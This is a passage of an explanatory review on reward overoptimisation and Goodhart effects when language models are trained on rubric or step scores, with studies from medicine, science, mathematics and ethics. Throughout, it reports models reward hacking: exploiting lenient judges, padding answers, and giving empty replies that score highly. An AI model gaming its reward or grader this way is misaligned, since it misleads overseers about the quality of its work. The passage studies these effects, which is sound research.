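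*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result for AI systems. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system keeps raising its objective as far as it can, and if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any were above its minimum, the system could still lower it slightly to raise an attribute in the objective.

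Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this alone need not leave the person worse off. Their main theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, under two conditions. Extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition. In the example with ten units of effort, the loss stops at 3.16 because b can't go below zero.

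In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its designers include only the first two in its objective. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes they choose.

It is unclear whether moral reasoning meets these conditions. In an answer of limited length, the words used to meet each criterion leave fewer for explaining why one consideration outweighs another. But the parts may also support each other, since a model that learns to notice the family's distress is better able to weigh it. If b stayed at 9 while training raised a from 1 to 10, the value of the answer would rise from 4.00 to 6.16. The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to its end, and best-of-16 selection stops far short of that. The theorem shows that an incomplete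 score can be ruinous, but it doesn't settle whether facts, rule application and form compete with weighing or assist it.

Component scores can also rise without better verdicts even when the objective leaves nothing out. Correct facts and valid steps are means to a good verdict, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies what happens when an objective gives some reward to a means. In its example, a system earns a large reward for reaching the real goal but then goes a long time without any. It can instead stay in an intermediate state and keep earning a twentieth as much. Staying gives a higher average reward, so the system never pursues the goal. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, but the example shows that a small reward for a means can be enough to keep a system from pursuing the goal.

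### Gao and colleagues' curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted to see how performance on a target changes as a model is optimised harder against a proxy for it. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

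To measure how far optimisation had moved a model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For every answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. For best-of-n selection there is a simple formula, using natural logarithms:

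KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of ordinary answers that the chosen answer beats. Without selection, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Choosing the best of n answers makes each value n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the formula for KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n. The result is 1.84 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. When answers can repeat, the true divergence may be smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter limits for that case.

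Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in the gold score. These curves fitted their data:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at distance d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper mislabels this distance as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

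With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the gold score has risen by 1. This is a KL of 4, or choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gold score is back where it started, but reaching that point would take more than 20 million answers per question. A developer who samples 16 is still on the rising part of the curve. Reinforcement learning has no similar built-in limit on how far it can go past the peak.

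Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. The pattern was much more erratic on single questions. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100 it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000 it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

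Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation in these methods and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In the model, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so optimising beyond what the data can support brings no further gain. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

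The gold score in these studies resembles a holistic grade, and none of the studies checked moral verdicts. A rubric applied by a strong judge is also a different proxy from a small reward model trained on comparisons. The curves make it reasonable to expect verdict quality to peak and then fall if a developer optimizes a component score hard enough, but they don't show where the peak would be.

### Sorting the cases

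In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart effects into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. One type, regressional, comes from the ordinary gap between a proxy and its target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Best-of-n selection is also regressional when the score has a weak positive link to the target, and the target then improves less than the score suggests.

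An extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches answers so unusual that the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason their gold scores eventually fell, because normally distributed, independent noise could not have caused a fall. They also see a resemblance to the omitted attributes described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy and its target are correlated but neither causes the other. Careful advisers may both cite the consent rule and judge well, but training a model to cite the rule won't by itself make it careful. Writing an argument for a verdict already chosen fits this type best.

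Adversarial effects arise when someone games the measure, as a model would if it learned to exploit the judge's blind spots. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this because their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak for it. That expectation does not carry over to current models.

### Whether moral reasons add up

All these models represent the quality of a verdict as a single quantity that the score measures imperfectly. Some moral philosophers doubt weighted sums for a more basic reason. In a weighted sum, an item's weight stays fixed whatever else is present, but the weight of a moral consideration may depend on the other considerations in the case.

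*The Significance of Value Additivity* calls value additive when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that value is additive. Good ingredients, for example, can make a disgusting dish. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized a common way of arguing in ethics that relies on a similar assumption. A philosopher compares two cases that differ in only one factor, finds that the verdict changes, and concludes that the factor matters in general. The inference is safe if each factor adds a fixed amount. Otherwise, a factor that changes the verdict in one pair of cases may have no effect in another.

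A promise to pay someone £100 is normally a reason to pay, and we can give it a weight of +3. If the other person lied to you but you promised nothing, the lie gives you no reason to pay, so its weight is 0. If you promised because of the lie, the weights add up to +3, but many people would say that you have no reason to pay at all. No fixed pair of weights gives the right total in all three cases.

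Jonathan Dancy is known for a stronger view, holism about reasons, on which a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy examines a puzzling case from Derek Parfit, in which adding extra people to a population makes it unequal. Parfit calls the inequality a bad feature but denies that it makes the outcome worse. A rubric that deducted two points for inequality could not represent that judgement.

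Defenders of general principles reply that such examples describe the reason incompletely. On their view, the reason to pay is a promise obtained without deception, which can have the same weight in every case. They can add that an additive picture explains why considerations seem to pull in different directions when we deliberate, and why it is useful to compare cases that differ in one respect. The reply has some force for rubrics like those in *MoReBench*, because an expert writes each one for a single case and can give a promise zero weight if it was obtained by a lie.

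A rubric adds up the merits of an answer, but the value of one merit can depend on the others. Citing the consent rule is worth much less in an argument that goes on to override it for a bad reason than in one that uses it, yet the rubric gives the same credit in both cases. An expert could write extra criteria for combinations, but 20 criteria already make 190 pairs, and deciding what each important pair is worth in the case at hand itself requires moral weighing.

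## What happened when models were trained on rubric scores in medicine and science?

Rubric training is easier to test in medicine and science than in ethics, because many claims in an answer are true or false whatever the reader's values. In the most detailed test, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) looked for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. They found that a weak judge increasingly gave credit for things the answers did not contain. Even with a good judge, training produced answers that scored higher on the rubric but looked worse to judges who did not have the rubric.

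### Two training judges and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with seven billion parameters, on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions. Each question had a rubric from RubricHub, Li and colleagues' collection. A judge scored 16 of the model's answers to each question, and GRPO reinforced the answers that scored above the average of those 16.

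They did this twice in each field, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which is also the judge in *MoReBench*. For evaluation, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics. The model in training never received rewards from the panel, so it could not learn which flawed answers the panel would accept.

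On answers from the starting model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and its mistakes were mostly generous. In science, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8 per cent of its decisions, and rejected one that the panel credited in only 4.4 per cent. Generous mistakes are more dangerous in training because training reinforces whatever earns credit.

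The weak and strong judges performed more similarly when measured against human experts on a separate set of answers. The weak judge had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for the strong judge and between 79.4 and 81.3 for the panel members. The gap between the two judges was four to six points on these ordinary answers, but it became much larger once a model was optimising against the judge.

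### Credit for criteria the answers did not meet

In the weak-judge runs, the judge's scores rose steeply, while the panel's rose less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, about halfway through training, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

To find out what the later training was teaching, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They call the wrongly credited share of these the exploitation rate:

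exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge has started to credit four criteria since the last check, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1. All three panel models reject the criteria weighted 3 and 1. Two of the models also reject one of the criteria weighted 2, but the third accepts it. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/8, or 50 per cent. The measure is conservative because the disputed criterion does not count as an error.

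| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate did not climb in the strong-judge runs, which used the same questions and rubrics. This comparison is needed because a rising rate alone does not show that the model was learning to exploit the judge. Once a model has mastered the easy criteria, more of its new credits will come from doubtful cases, where judges make more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

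HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, served as an outside check. The starting model scored 21.4 out of 100. The model trained with the weak judge reached 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). Training had gone on too long, but the model still finished 6.3 points above where it started. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6.

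The study also used language models to diagnose why the judge had wrongly credited 53,447 criteria and to sort the mistakes by kind. The moral examples in this table are invented and refer to the hidden-diagnosis case.

| Mistake | Share | Invented criterion | Invented answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Says the patient is competent and explains why the decision is therefore hers | Says only that she is competent |
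| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | States that concealment would require staff to lie to her | Says staff should follow the family's wishes |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | Explains her claim to know her diagnosis | Praises respect for patients in general |

The judges were told to count a criterion with several parts as met only if every part was met, so giving credit when only some parts were met broke an explicit rule. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes, and that mix hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes reflect general limits of rubric checking. That is plausible, though the evidence comes from only two judges, both from OpenAI.

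### A signal for when to stop

The exploitation rate is expensive, since three frontier models have to mark every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to a question. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

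gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative because an answer written to fit a rubric is less likely when the rubric is absent. If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. If training raises the first average to −1.2 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.3, which means the model has come closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it.

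In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the weak-judge medical runs at all three model sizes, stopping when the gap was narrowest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its peak on a 100-point scale. Stopping when the training judge's score was highest would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below.

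The measurements for this signal also show that the model could meet most of the rubric criteria before training. With the rubric in its instructions, the starting model scored 0.75 in medicine, about twice the weak-judge model's highest score without it. Training largely taught the model to guess which points a rubric would contain. Zhu and Lazar found much the same with small models in ethics.

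A developer cannot use the gap to detect a poor rubric, because the gap is measured against answers written to satisfy that rubric. In both strong-judge runs, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but the answers from those runs still had a serious problem.

### Higher scores and worse answers

For the strong-judge medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model with the starting model on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the final model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when judging without them. The published counts, which cover only the 432 questions where both comparisons had a majority winner, give 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.

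The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Starting model | Final model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
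| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, which accounts for the fall in conciseness and probably for much of the fall in factual correctness. The researchers also compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01).

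The rubrics mostly rewarded the model for writing more. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence-based ones held 90.2 per cent of the weight, those that penalise errors or unwanted content held 8.6 per cent, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of penalty criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Weighted by each group's share of the rubric, the rise adds 13.4 points to the score and the fall subtracts 0.2, so a developer watching the total would barely notice the fall.

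Rubric scores and the ratings of judges without rubrics also diverged on safety, but by less. The score on criteria for including a disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor, rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, one of the largest gains. But the judges rated the final model's answers as slightly less safe.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because it is easier to list what an answer should include than the ways it can go wrong. The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, since they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They note that the pattern is weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5 per cent of the weight is on avoiding errors. But that comparison uses the same trained model, and the judges without rubrics never saw HealthBench's criteria. The smaller drop in those judges' ratings must therefore come from the questions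 or from the answers, which were also much shorter on HealthBench.

The judges without rubrics had to rate conciseness and the other qualities before giving an overall rating, and their instructions said that an answer listing many items and getting several wrong should score below a shorter, accurate one. This is sensible for medical advice, but it means their overall ratings were not purely holistic. Judges without that instruction might have rated the long answers higher. The human experts only checked how well the panel marks individual criteria, so no person confirmed that the starting model's answers were better overall.

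Overall quality fell in all four runs. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The better judge helped a good deal, but even the science model trained with it beat its starting model on only 37.6 per cent of questions. Each setting had a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

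### Repeating the judge-error result

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence between judges with newer models. The paper proposes a remedy, but the results described here come from the ordinary training runs it includes for comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to questions from other benchmarks. For the largest model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. If the stronger judge were merely stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have fallen as the training judge's rose. Like the first study, this one comes from Scale AI, and the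 two share an author, so it is not a fully independent replication.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), a group led from Tsinghua University, took a more controlled approach in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted a known bias in the judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself, so they could track the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a model trained without the bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4, while one trained with the bonus for self-praise dropped to 36.1.

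Models trained on an instruction-following dataset learned to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116 and one for self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, good answers used the favoured words slightly more often than poor ones did, and contained self-praise less often. Training therefore reinforced the words along with the good answers, before the shortcut had become a problem. If the same holds in ethics, models would learn early in training to do things like cite the consent rule, because good answers often cite it too.

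### Studies in which quality improved

A year earlier, *Rubrics as Rewards* reported large gains from the same kind of training, again with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In its best method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating. This beat training on a 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, in relative terms. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because GPT-4o-mini also graded that test. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so a lenient judge can't explain the gain there. The paper also found that removing the criteria that warn against errors left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. A language model had written those criteria, and they may have been too vague to matter.

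The strongest contrary evidence comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. A frozen copy of the starting model judged the plans against rubrics that a language model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, and they preferred the trained model's plans 70 per cent of the time. When all three experts on a goal agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for 2. The experts also expected the trained model's plans to lead to better research outcomes.

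This result contradicts any general claim that rubric training makes whole answers worse. The design differed from the Scale AI study's in ways that probably helped. Plans had a 750-word limit, and a plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part followed all seven general guidelines, one of which was to have no overlooked flaws. Every criterion therefore carried some penalty for errors. Goel and colleagues also used the model from step 100, because after about step 120 the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score began to diverge from it.

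Even so, the experts found the new plans less feasible and slightly less clear. They preferred the new plans on feasibility only 36.4 per cent of the time. The guidelines did ask for plans that save cost and effort, but the training judge was bad at checking this. Its efficiency scores rose during training, while the stronger judge's fell.

In the same study, a panel of frontier models compared the plans under the experts' guidelines, and its agreement with the experts was only 0.297, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such panels can be unreliable on single answers even when they get the overall direction right.

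Results can also depend on the training questions. Vague questions tend to produce vague criteria, which a judge cannot apply consistently. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on general questions from users. Rubric training with the original questions lowered its score on ArenaHard, where a judge compares whole responses, from 71.0 to 68.6. With the questions rewritten as specific scenarios, the score rose to 76.5. Accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about short stories with definite answers, rose from 64.5 to 68.8 per cent with the rewritten questions and barely moved with the original ones, though these figures come from single runs.

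### From medicine to ethics

The conditions that led to inflated scores in medicine also exist in moral rubrics. Criteria in *MoReBench* often have several parts, and avoiding errors accounts for 9.8 per cent of its weight, close to the 8.6 per cent in the medical rubrics. Using a strong judge should reduce the credit given by mistake, but models will still be rewarded for saying more.

The Amazon study contains a hint of this. Rubric training on the original questions raised the model's *MoReBench* score from 50.7 to 53.1, although none of the training was designed to teach ethics. Training on mathematics problems instead raised the score to 53.0 without a length penalty, but lowered it to 48.7 with one. These are also single runs, but it seems unlikely that mathematics training without a length penalty improved the model's moral judgement as much as the rubrics did.

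Other parts of the medical result apply less well to moral reasoning. Longer medical answers were worse partly because they contained more false claims. A moral answer makes fewer claims that a reference work could refute, so padding it may do less harm, or a different harm, such as making it harder to find the consideration that should decide the case. Rubric writers in medicine can also work from good reference answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, training on rubrics that a model wrote with such an answer gave a HealthBench score of 35.9 per cent, compared with 32.0 per cent for rubrics written without one. For a hard moral case, any reference answer would be one side's answer. Only 377 of the study's 20,166 medical questions concern medical ethics, so its overall results are very weak evidence about moral questions.

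Mahmoud and colleagues measured whole answers and did not test separately whether the main medical recommendation got worse. Where there was an answer key, as in GPQA-Diamond and MuSR, rubric training improved final answers or left them about the same. But the science rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* could reward the correct conclusion directly. For example, one question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and one of the two highest-weighted criteria requires the answer to say ethanol. The largest difference in the moral case is that a rubric designed to be neutral between defensible verdicts usually has no such criterion, so the gains on science questions give little reason to expect better moral verdicts from the same training.

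## What happened when models were trained on scores for single reasoning steps?

The medical experiments measured whole answers, so they could not show whether a model's conclusions got worse along with its writing. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so researchers can compare how good a model's steps look with how often its final answers are right. Some models trained on step scores learned to write text that scored almost perfectly but solved no problems, while others became slightly more accurate than models trained on answer checks alone.

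### Scoring a solution step by step

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct. Developers train it on solutions with labelled steps. The labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematics solutions, or from another language model. A cheaper method uses the answer key. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model finish each solution eight times from a given step, and counted the step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. This method mislabels some steps because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

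The label for a whole solution is the position of its first wrong step. Suppose the model gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, and the probability that there is no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the labelled position. Steps after the first error don't affect training, because it is often unclear what would count as correct once a solution has gone wrong.

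To compare solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number, and how they combine them matters a great deal. For example, suppose solution A has three decent steps, while solution B has five good steps and one bad one.

| Rule | A (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | B (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.12 | A |
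| Average | 0.80 | 0.78 | A |
| Sum | 2.40 | 4.70 | B |

Adding two more steps that each score 0.9 would raise B's average to 0.81, above A's, without fixing the bad step. Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* that adding steps to the end of a solution can raise its average score but can never raise its minimum.

The best rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, the minimum and the product both make sense. But if the labels came from finishing the solution several times, each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score then works best, because it already reflects the earlier steps. Moral rubrics such as those in *MoReBench* use a weighted sum, which is why the advice to leave the sick climber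 behind still got most of the points.

### The original case for checking steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues set out the safety argument for looking at steps. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, they measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. They were especially interested in the second kind of error because it is much harder to filter out. A tutoring program can discard a solution with the wrong answer, but a student may learn a bad method from one that happens to reach the right answer.

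Hunter Lightman and colleagues then compared the two kinds of supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained reward models on the same solutions to harder problems and varied only whether the labels covered each step or just the outcome. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such methods, puts the gain at about 8 per cent. Lightman and colleagues warned that the problems they used may exaggerate the main weakness of checking final answers, which is that a flawed solution can reach the right answer and count as correct.

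In this comparison, the reward models chose among solutions that a fixed model had already written. A reward model can do this well and still fail as a training reward, because training changes the solutions it has to score.

### High scores on unsolved problems

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested step scorers before and during such training. The researchers edited solutions in ways that either kept the mathematics intact or damaged it, and measured how the scores changed in two families of open process reward models, Skywork and Qwen. The table gives the average change for the seven-billion-parameter model in each family, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

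| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add redundant words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers were stable under rewording but reacted unevenly to damaged logic. The paper's text and its summary statistics disagree about which scorer did better on solutions paired with an unrelated question. Some small drops in score are defensible. One published example inserts the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, which need not spoil the calculation that follows. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen scorer, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched, even though the prose was as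 fluent as before.

The researchers then trained a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, using the step score as the only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3 to 4 per cent. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent, combines these two runs.

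These runs show that the reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but they are poor evidence that training on step scores makes a model worse at mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues do not report the accuracy before training, but such a small model can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little accuracy to lose. Accuracy also never rose noticeably during training, whereas the target in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured first rises and then falls. Tiwari and colleagues did not run a comparison with a reward for right answers. A model that almost never solves a problem would rarely have earned that reward, so it might have learned just as little.

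To find out what the model had learned from the Skywork scorer, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems from the 2025 examination without changing the mathematics. Before rewording, the trained model's solutions scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model's. Rewording cut the trained model's average to 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43 per cent of the total gain of 0.395, to style. The other 57 per cent remained after rewording, so it came from the content of the solutions. But the trained model was still not solving the training problems, so better reasoning probably does not explain most of that remainder.

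Rewording had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02. The Skywork scorers differ in size, but the comparison suggests that a scorer can pass a test for stylistic bias and still have a bias that a model will learn to exploit in training. The weak medical judge had a similar problem.

### Elaborate errors and empty answers

Training on Skywork's scores produced long, elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. The model trained on Qwen's scores ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The results differed because the scorers measure different things. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so it rewards text that looks like progress. Qwen identifies the first wrong step, and a reply that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step.

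In moral rubrics, presence-based criteria encourage a model to write more, while criteria that penalise errors encourage it to avoid saying anything that could be wrong. About 90 per cent of the weight in *MoReBench* is on presence-based criteria, so training on it seems more likely to produce elaborate answers than cautious ones, as happened in medicine.

Models can also end up giving empty answers because of how the step scores are combined. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained three Qwen models on step scores. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and they found that this ruined training almost immediately. To illustrate why, take an invented solution whose first two steps set out the problem and whose last two contain faulty algebra.

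| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2. Plans a method | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3. Faulty algebra | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4. Faulty algebra | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When each step gets the sum of the scores from that point on, training makes the restating and planning more likely and the algebra less likely, so the model learns to plan and then stop. If each step instead gets the lowest of those scores, all four steps become less likely, as they would if the model were penalised for a wrong final answer. With this rule, Cheng and colleagues got accuracy comparable to that from training on answer checks, with about 30 per cent as many training steps.

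Using the minimum delayed the problem but did not remove it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues trained three Qwen models with that rule and two step scorers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). Both scorers learned from the solutions in PRM800K. One used the human labels, while the other relied instead on the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being right or wrong.

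With the human-labelled scorer, all three models eventually collapsed into empty or nearly empty replies, one of them in fewer than 50 rounds. The scorer rated these replies at about 0.65. With the unsupervised scorer, the two models specialised in mathematics finished training without any sign of reward hacking, but the general-purpose model began to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote down the two cases and went no further. Such replies scored between 0.94 and 0.99, even though they contained no answer.

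Surprisingly, the scorer trained on human labels was easier to exploit than the unsupervised one. To test one explanation, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another scorer in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels generated by the unsupervised scorer. The model trained with this new scorer did not give empty replies, but it still exploited the scorer by packing a whole solution into a single step. The pattern of labels therefore seems to matter more than the training procedure, though the researchers do not claim to know exactly why.

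### Credit for plausible wrong steps

Step scorers also make errors on ordinary solutions, and they tend to accept too many wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven-billion-parameter Qwen scorer accepted 95.4 per cent of correct steps on a standard test, but also 69.3 per cent of wrong ones. By contrast, a scorer called GenPRM accepted only 26 per cent of the wrong steps but rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

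They attribute the generous scores partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1 per cent of the steps are correct but only 14.2 per cent of the full solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong even when most of its other steps are correct. A scorer that called every step correct would be right nearly three quarters of the time. This explanation applies less directly to the Qwen scorer, which Zhang and colleagues trained on their own data with labels generated by models. But their data probably had a similar imbalance, because they removed every step after the first error.

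Accepting wrong work does more damage than rejecting good work. Let p be the share of a model's solutions that are right and α the share of wrong solutions that the scorer passes. If the scorer passes every right solution, then the chance that best-of-n selection delivers a right one cannot exceed

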